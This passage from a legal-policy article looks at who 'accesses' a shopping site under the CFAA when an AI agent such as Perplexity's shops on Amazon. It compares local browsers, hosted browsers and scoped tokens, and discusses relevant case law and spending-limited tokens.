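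| Arrangement | Who contacts the shop | Who probably "accesses" it under the CFAA | Can the shop limit the agent separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's own browser | The user's computer | The user | Only if it recognizes the agent |
| Hosted browser, signed in as the user | The vendor's computer | Unsettled, possibly the vendor | Only if it recognizes the agent, which is often easier |
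| Account that the vendor manages | Usually the vendor's computer | The vendor | Yes |
| Scoped token on the vendor's server | The vendor's computer | The vendor, with the shop's permission | Yes |

The arrangement with the least legal risk for the developer also gives the agent the most access and the shop the least information. In *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools use. A developer who followed this advice might move an agent from a hosted browser with few logins into the user's everyday browser with dozens. However, software on the user's computer could hold a scoped token, which doesn't have to be on the vendor's server. The user's computer would then still be the one contacting the shop.

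Two older cases point in different directions for hosted browsers. In *Cablevision*, a copyright case, a court held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder made the copies, although the company owned the equipment. A hosted browser's vendor could argue that its users likewise make the visits. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and, as Goldman understands the facts, helped relay their purchase requests. He suggests that courts may look closely at how much a vendor does to help.

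The distinction between the user's computer and the vendor's also has little technical basis. Educated Guesswork observes that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, so the agent would keep working without a connection, and doubts that Amazon would be happier. Conversely, a vendor could use an agent on the user's computer to send requests the user never asked for. A legal test based on who directs the requests would handle both cases better than one based on which computer sends them.

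### Sites that offer an interface

Some sites do offer programs narrower access, as Google does with its Calendar scopes, so the ruling can't have removed every reason to offer it. With a token, a developer doesn't have to deal with pages that change and sites that block agents. Google also loses little when another program moves an appointment, but Amazon may lose advertising income when another program does the shopping.

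Budgeting apps are a better test case because banks disliked how those apps logged in. Those logins helped push many banks to offer tokens, though the prospect of a legal mandate may also have mattered. The tokens mostly let apps read account data, not make payments. By analogy, Amazon might let agents track orders and start returns long before it lets them choose products.

The panel did not rule out claims against Perplexity for harm the assistant causes. If courts made developers pay for purchases by misled agents, Perplexity would have a reason to ask Amazon for a token with a $50 limit, because the limit would protect Perplexity's money as well as the customer's.
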